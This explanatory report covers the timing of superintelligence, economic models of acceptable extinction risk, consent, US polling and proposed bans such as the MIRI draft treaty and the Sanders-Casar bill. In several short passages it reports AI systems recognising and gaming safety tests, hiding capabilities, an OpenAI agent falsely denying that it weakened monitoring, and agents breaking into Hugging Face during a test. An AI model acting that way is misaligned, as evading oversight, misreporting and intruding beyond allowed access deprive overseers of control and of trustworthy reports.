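| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
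| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is high, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. He chose that rate because it gives an average of 40 remaining years if everyone's chance of dying stays constant. But the chance is low for most people and rises steeply in old age, so far fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than his model implies. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under his formula is eight months. With a death rate of 0.76 percent, it is about eleven years. That is slightly too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but it is much more accurate than eight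 months.

Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He advises developers to reach that capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing the system widely, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers.

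In one version of the model, developers test the system during the pause and launch it sooner if it passes. Bostrom assumes that a system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time. But some AI systems can already recognise when they are being tested, and a dangerous system that could do this might pass far more often than Bostrom assumes.

### Growth against extinction

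The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. In the first model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up" and serve only to show how the trade-off works.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. The value of a year of life rises relative to consumption as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra money.

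How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not start in either case.

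Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same lifespans | Infinite consumption, same lifespans | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one. The case for taking a large risk therefore rests mainly on life-extending treatments, and it would be much weaker if narrow AI or ordinary research could provide them. Bostrom agrees that good anti-ageing treatments would make a long delay more attractive. He says that if people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years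 before launching one.

### What the sums leave out

The largest omission from Bostrom's calculations is people who have not yet been born. In earlier work he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity more likely to survive, because the future could contain so many people. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the new analysis, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think only existing people's interests matter ethically, but that governments give those interests far more weight than those of people in the distant future.

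Jones does count future people, but this does not always lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because later generations would live longer too. This result depends on adding up everyone's well-being, so that the longer lives people would have if humanity survived can outweigh a larger chance of extinction.

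The formula with *L* also treats every outcome except extinction as a success. Yampolskiy worries that people might survive as a machine's abused pets, and a thousand years of that could be worse than death. Bostrom, by contrast, points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, so the chance of extinction could be lower than the chance of losing control. Neither possibility shows how much it matters if people live well but no longer run their own affairs.

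Averages also leave out people's dislike of large gambles. The 50 percent limit for *L* = 80 is like a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying today, and Bostrom accepts that few people would take it. He tries a formula from health economics in which each extra year is worth a little less than the last. Without discounting, this lowers the limit only to about 40 percent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

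The average also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose that success gave half of humanity 1,000 years and left the other half with their usual 40. The average would be 520 years, and the formula would allow a 92 percent risk, even though half the people would risk their lives for no gain. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst-off should therefore move faster. This assumes that the treatments would reach them. He leaves aside how the benefits might differ between countries, or between the developers and everyone else.

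Bostrom and Jones treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that accounting for their view could lower the acceptable risk.

### Betting with other people's lives

Even a complete calculation of the risks and benefits would not settle who may act on it. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, but the builders of a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy people who had refused it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made this objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that its analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that someone can work out the trade-offs to inform a decision without claiming the right to make it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means the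 paper does not answer the argument from consent.

Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die before anyone can ask her. A defender of superintelligence could say that humanity is in a similar position, since people are dying now and there is no time to ask everyone. But most people are neither unconscious nor about to die, and they could at least take part in a collective decision. Häggström calls Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist". He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

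Many people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save her. On that view, a company wrongs the people its superintelligence kills, but it does not wrong people who die of old age by declining to build one. Utilitarians reject the distinction and judge actions only by their results. Contractualists would not let many small benefits outweigh one person's death, though the benefit to a dying patient is not small.

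A ban is harder to defend than a failure to help, because it stops someone else from attempting a rescue. A dying patient would have a serious complaint against a government that blocked the only treatment that might save her. But a regulator could reasonably refuse her a drug that had a one-in-ten chance of starting a fatal epidemic, even if it was certain to cure her.

There is also a practical reason not to leave the decision to the builders. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish developers should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, even if they value their own survival. A company's owners could expect a large share of the benefits, while everyone would bear the danger.

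### How large do researchers think the risk is?

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey was carried out in October 2023, before most of the recent advances. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

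AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three of four similar questions produced a median of 5 percent and the other 10 percent, so the result does not depend on one choice of words. But according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk.

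Newer surveys are less informative about what researchers think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a similar question and found a mean of 50.5 percent before the event, but people who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be unusually worried about it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question. Their answers are hardly independent evidence, since the models were trained on text discussing the same estimates.

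The September 2026 warnings came from people who work on the systems. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him, leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment. Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, also said that Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem, according to the journalist Yashar Ali (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that OpenAI's leaders had given their own warnings a few days earlier.

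In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued against giving up on control in Yampolskiy's survey, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Security experts interviewed by Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction* thought the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight but not panic.

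### What the estimates are worth

These numbers are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against past results, as weather forecasters can check theirs against thousands of days of weather. The estimates also cover different events. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, the 2023 question included permanent disempowerment at any time, and Williams's figure depends on what governments do. Experts also disagree widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent and Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent.

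The numbers also matter morally because people are responsible for how they act on what they believe. A driver who thinks her brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing is reckless if she takes passengers down a mountain without telling them, even if a mechanic later finds nothing wrong. Likewise, a developer who believes the risk is 10 percent cannot excuse himself by pointing out that the estimate is unreliable. An employee's estimate isn't necessarily the company's, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

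At a 10 percent risk of extinction, delaying superintelligence by a year is better for people now alive if the delay removes about a fourteenth of that risk. Anyone who thinks a year of safety research would achieve that much should want to wait, even if only existing people count and success would end all death. That includes a builder who accepts the 10 percent risk and appeals to Bostrom to argue that the benefits are worth it.

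The builder's remaining defence is that a less careful competitor would use the year to get ahead. This may be a good reason for one company not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify opposing a delay that would also bind its competitors.

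## What has the public said when asked?

Most Americans tell pollsters that nobody should build a superintelligence until people know it is safe, and very few want companies to build one as fast as they can. But when a poll also offers strict safety rules, most people prefer those to a ban on more powerful AI. The polls are good evidence that the public does not support the companies, but weaker evidence of what it would choose instead. Pollsters have rarely asked people outside the United States about superintelligence.

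### Buy-in as a condition

The best-known demand for public approval is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence that would end only if scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and if there was also "strong public buy-in".

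The signatories agree on little else. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported 32,214 signatures soon after the launch, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015. That is about one person in 60,000 worldwide, and petition signers are self-selected, so the count does not measure public opinion as a whole.

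*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats both conditions. A coalition wrote its 33 principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Under another of its principles, decisions about AI's role in transforming society need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree".

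Neither document defines buy-in. Mowshowitz thinks the Statement does not have to propose a particular policy, because its purpose is to let people know how many others oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. But a government that adopted the ban would eventually need to know when it could lift it. It could look for buy-in in several ways:

- An opinion poll is quick, and anyone can repeat it. But the people who answer it decide nothing, and many have given the question a minute's thought.
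- A vote in a legislature has legal force, and members can hear evidence and amend the proposal. Voters, however, mostly elected them for other reasons.
- A referendum asks every voter directly. Somebody has to reduce the issue to one question, and whoever writes that question has a lot of influence.
- A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen residents, who hear from experts, discuss the matter and make recommendations. They learn far more than most voters do, but there are few of them and a government can ignore them.

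Governments can combine these methods. Before Ireland legalised abortion, an assembly of 99 citizens made recommendations, a parliamentary committee considered them, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Neither document specifies whether two-thirds would be "strong" buy-in for superintelligence, or whether the public in question is one country's or the world's.

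The Statement also requires public buy-in only to lift the ban, so a government could impose the ban without asking anyone. Supporters can defend this with the argument from consent, but the ban would also affect patients hoping for a cure without their consent.

### What Americans have told pollsters

The institute released its Statement together with a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at virtually all mental tasks. The description said supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

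Of those adults, 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent thought developers should do so only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette counted both groups, 64 percent in all, as "not bought in". It counted 16 percent as "bought in", meaning they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only 5 percent chose "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

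These labels come closest to a working definition of buy-in, but they mix the Statement's two conditions, safety and strong buy-in. The 34 percent did not object to superhuman AI as such. If scientists agreed that it was safe and everyone in that group then approved, support would rise from 16 to 50 percent, with 30 percent still opposed and the rest undecided. The safety condition could therefore be met without what most people would call strong buy-in.

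Fifty-eight percent of respondents also called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to. Another 23 percent called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it, which is hard to believe. The share was almost the same for each of the other five risks listed, so some people probably misread the question or clicked through without reading it.

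The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll that made people choose between policies. The institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people had volunteered to join. Its main questions set two policies side by side:

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
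| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The standards would require companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models. The ban would stop anyone from building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. The option without regulation would leave users solely responsible for illegal activity.

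In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported the bill's plan to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, while 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans. The firm published the results the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it had probably finished most of its interviews before his warning became news.

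### Why the answers seem to conflict

Two-thirds of voters turned down a ban in June and two-thirds supported one in September, but this could have happened without anyone changing their mind. A voter might like mandatory standards best, a ban second best and no regulation least. She would choose standards in the first two rows of the table and the ban in the third. If Data for Progress then asked her whether she supports a pause and a ban, without mentioning standards, she may well say yes, because she would be comparing the bill with what exists now.

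The June figures suggest that many voters think this way. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 42 percent chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. The AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern with data centres. Support for banning a local one was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no special rules for AI, and 38 percent when the alternative came with safeguards.

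The polls also asked about different bans. The June ban would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, including ones that might be useful and fairly safe. The permanent part of the September proposal covered only superintelligence, so a person could consistently support it and oppose the June ban.

Even the choice between standards and a ban is unclear. The June poll described standards that would prevent AI from evading human control. Nobody knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence, so a regulator who applied the standards literally would have to ban building one. People who chose standards may have assumed that engineers know how to meet them.

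Across the polls, few people wanted unrestricted development. In the June poll, only 8 percent of voters preferred no regulation to standards, and only 17 percent preferred no regulation to a ban. Most people also wanted proof of safety before anyone builds a system smarter than humans, though the size of the majority depended on the wording: 64 percent in Bryson Gillette's poll, 69 percent in the one published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and 82 percent in the June poll. The June question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to raise agreement.

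The most lopsided result came from a poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose question was also the most lopsided. Pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI. In one, humans stay in charge, society protects children and privacy, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the other, AI moves fast with few heavy rules, and markets decide what works. Respondents chose the first by 80 percent to 10, but a voter who cared only about children's safety would have chosen it too.

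### Other sponsors and other countries

The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for the policy its polls supported, so surveys from sponsors without that aim are a useful check. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* on a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Eighty percent of respondents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development.

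In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can want both safety rules and an American lead, but they might have to choose if the rules slowed American companies and not Chinese ones. Gallup's results do not show which they would give up.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a smaller majority for regulation. University researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026, and 59 percent wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while a quarter preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. That quarter is three times the share who chose no regulation in June, perhaps because "minimal" sounds more reasonable than "none" and the question included a reason for choosing it.

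The Rutgers survey also raises doubts about how well informed these opinions are. Fifty-nine percent of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked to mark twelve statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, respondents got 48 percent right on average, when guessing would have given about 50 percent. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, and the group's average score was 49 percent.

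It is unclear whether better-informed people are more worried about AI. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 79 percent of the highest scorers on a test of AI knowledge considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. But the test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so it partly measured awareness of the dangers. By contrast, people who wanted development to continue were more likely to rate their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

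All of these polls surveyed Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population and are unusually worried about AI. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 percent across the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. Pew did not ask about superintelligence, so the results cannot show how people in those countries would vote on building one. But they are a reason not to treat American majorities as the opinion of humanity.

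### Is it tyranny to build without asking?

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres makes the consent argument in political terms. Torres points out that the heads of the leading companies often praise democracy. In 2016 Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, because he would resent others deciding his future without him. OpenAI never created the board. Dario Amodei says superintelligence built in the right way could bring a renaissance of liberal democracy. Torres calls it "a form of tyranny" for the companies to promise people a voice after superintelligence is built while refusing them one on whether to build it.

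Torres also predicts that the public would probably end the whole AI enterprise if it could vote, and this is the weakest part of the case. The evidence is mostly about AI at work and in daily life. A survey by the jobs website Glassdoor found that the share of US employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent. But people can dislike their employer's chatbot and still want AI research to continue. Nearly three-quarters of American adults have used a major AI tool, according to Rutgers, and in June voters preferred regulated progress to a halt by three to one. In a vote on superintelligence alone, the public might well side with Torres.

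Opinion polls are not consent, as one reply to Torres points out. Someone who answers a survey has not authorised or vetoed anything, so even a favourable poll would not give a company permission to build a superintelligence. But this reply doesn't help the companies, because Torres's main complaint is that nobody obtained permission, and that would stand without the polls.

A stronger reply is that elected governments have allowed AI development. Companies in a free country must obey the law, but they do not normally need a public vote before they make something new. Voters who want a different law can elect different people. American officials have also heard the warnings. Transformer reports that in 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI.

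But a government that has not banned something has not necessarily approved it. Legislatures are slow, and superintelligence was hardly an issue when voters elected most of their current members. The Future of Life Institute reports that in an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Governments' silence is also becoming harder to read as agreement. Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, and in September, as the institute's president Anthony Aguirre (2026) noted, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to build it.

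The companies could answer that they are more open than the law requires. Anthropic, for instance, publishes the constitution it trains Claude to follow. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that transparency is not the same as democratic authorisation. No democratic body had the authority to decide what went into the constitution. Anthropic's own researchers have shown that companies can involve the public, by training a model on a constitution that members of the public helped to write. That constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility than the company's version did.

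Another objection to Torres's remedy is that if building superintelligence would violate people's rights, a majority cannot waive those rights for everyone else. Few people would accept a dangerous medical experiment on a whole town because 60 percent of its residents had voted for it. Torres could reply that a vote is still better than a decision by a few executives, which is surely right. But then the case depends on who has the authority to decide for everybody, and no longer on each person's consent.

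### When a public decision binds those who disagree

Political philosophers have several accounts of when people should accept a decision they voted against. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* applies these accounts to a superintelligence that holds political power. The accounts also help with the earlier decision of whether to build one.

Jürgen Habermas argued that a law is legitimate only if it comes out of real discussion among free and equal citizens. A two-minute online survey does not meet that standard, but a referendum could if people had time to hear both sides and AI companies could not drown out the opposition with advertising. The Irish procedure came closer because an assembly had examined the question in public before the vote.

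David Estlund warns against what he calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that knowing more gives people the right to rule. This helps explain why the Statement has a second condition. A scientific consensus could establish that a superintelligence would be safe, but not that everyone else must accept living with it.

The public seems happy to give experts a large role. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators were among the most popular answers. Democracies already delegate to experts. A legislature lets a central bank set interest rates, but it defines the bank's task, questions its governors in public and can replace them. Buy-in could likewise take the form of a law creating an expert agency with the power to approve or refuse each advanced system.

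The comparison with central banks is weaker under Joseph Raz's account of legitimacy. He thinks an authority is legitimate if people do better, by their own reasons, by following it than by deciding for themselves, as long as they can judge its record. People can judge a central bank on decades of inflation figures, but while an AI agency could build a record on weaker systems, it would have none on superintelligence when it made its most important decision.

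Philip Pettit's theory of domination gives the word "tyranny" its clearest meaning. He defines domination as the power to interfere in other people's lives without being under their control, whether or not anyone uses that power, so even a kind master dominates his slave. By this standard, a company that could build a superintelligence and ignore the law would dominate everyone, however good its intentions. Torres's charge is exaggerated today because legislatures can still stop the companies, but it would become more accurate if governments lost that ability.

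The same test applies to the superintelligence itself. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that a superintelligence in government would dominate people even if it treated them well, because they could not effectively overrule it. The ordinary checks would also fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, a legislature can still replace its leaders. But people could not judge a much more capable system's explanations, assess its performance or be sure that their sanctions worked, because all three require them to evaluate the system independently. A majority that voted for such a system might never find out whether it did what they wanted.

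Someone who judges governments only by their results could reject this argument. She might say that if a superintelligence made everyone healthier, richer and safer, it would not matter that nobody could overrule it. But people would need an independent way to tell good results from bad, and the system might understand those results far better than they did and could influence how they measured them.

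Under most of these theories, a public decision binds dissenters if they had a fair chance to argue their case, the decision respects their basic rights, and they can still try to reverse it. A ban can meet the last requirement because a later parliament can repeal it. Approval for a system that nobody could overrule would not meet it, even if 90 percent of voters were in favor.

A series of acceptable decisions could still have the same result. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes how legislatures might give a system more and more authority because it had done well so far, or let it exceed its mandate in an emergency and approve this afterwards. Each step could have majority support, and people might end up unable to take the authority back. A law could reduce this danger by making every approval expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it, but only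 while people could still enforce the expiry.

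## Could governments stop or regulate the building of superintelligence?

Governments could probably stop most attempts to build a superintelligence for several years, because the work still requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. So far they have chosen not to. The heads of the leading AI companies asked for limits in September 2026 and again in November, but by early December the United States had passed no new law and China had dismissed the idea of slowing down.

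### A treaty to forbid it

The most detailed plan for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary that four MIRI researchers published in November 2025. Countries that joined would promise not to build a superintelligence and to stop anyone on their territory from building one. Nobody knows exactly how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous, so the draft restricts what makes AI systems more capable, namely research into better methods and the amount of computing used in training.

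To train a neural network, developers repeatedly adjust its numbers until its outputs improve. The draft measures this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

| Computing used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
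| More than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for jobs such as driving cars.

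Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

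Sixteen H100s running at a realistic half of their top speed would take about four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a hidden cluster of that size could hardly produce a prohibited model. But it could pass 10<sup>22</sup> in about two weeks, so its owners could secretly do some training that the treaty required them to report.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. Each council member could veto decisions. The head of a technical body could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build a superintelligence, treaty members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then "disrupt" the project by other means.

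Much of the proposed regulation is modeled on nuclear treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs. A ban on superintelligence would have to work better than that and never fail, because the MIRI researchers consider even one superintelligence built despite a ban as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

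The researchers concede that the ban would have serious drawbacks. People would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They admit that there was no political will for such a treaty at the time of writing. They suggest starting with measures that build trust between countries and adding restrictions in stages.

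The draft may already be partly out of date because it restricts training on the assumption that nobody has yet trained a system that is dangerous to run. If somebody has, or if AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be much more intrusive. Anthropic told prospective investors this autumn that it might "imminently" reach the point where AI dramatically accelerates its progress, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need those extra controls.

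### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill for a US ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy a superintelligence, and other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

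The agency would monitor advanced systems, have developers remove dangerous abilities such as ignoring a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

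It defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches human performance "artificial general intelligence", not superintelligence.

Whether the definition covers existing models depends on which humans the agency compares them with. Today's best models almost certainly outperform a typical adult at a broad range of tasks, including programming, translation and mathematics. They do not outperform the best experts at everything, but the definition does not require that. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, so the sponsors presumably do not want to destroy every chatbot, but a court would have to interpret the wording of the law. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius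 to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes the bill as covering only systems that *exceed* human ability. That definition would be narrower but would still not specify which humans count.

The bill also defines superintelligence as a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This definition is closer to what people fear, but no agency could safely test for this ability by letting a system try. It would have to rely on weaker evidence, and a system that recognised the test might hide what it could do.

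Another provision could affect existing models even if neither definition did. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. This autumn, one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied having weakened the company's monitoring, so at least one existing model seems to have that ability.

The MIRI draft mostly avoids these problems by counting computing operations, which inspectors can measure. But the count is only an indirect measure of how capable a system is, because a better method can produce a more capable system with fewer operations. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between a vague rule about capabilities and an exact rule about computing, or let an expert agency keep adjusting the exact rule.

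Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

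### Powers the US government has already used

American officials can force a company to withdraw a model without any new law. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

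This system mainly controls the release of models, but much of the danger comes before that. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company could use a powerful model for its own research without ever selling it. The rules are also unclear to outsiders. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework. Without published rules, companies cannot know what they have to do, and voters cannot tell whether officials are protecting the public or punishing a company they dislike.

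Two days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had asked for a more formal approach. He wanted the law to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

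On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself. AI was speeding up its own development, he wrote, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
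- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing.

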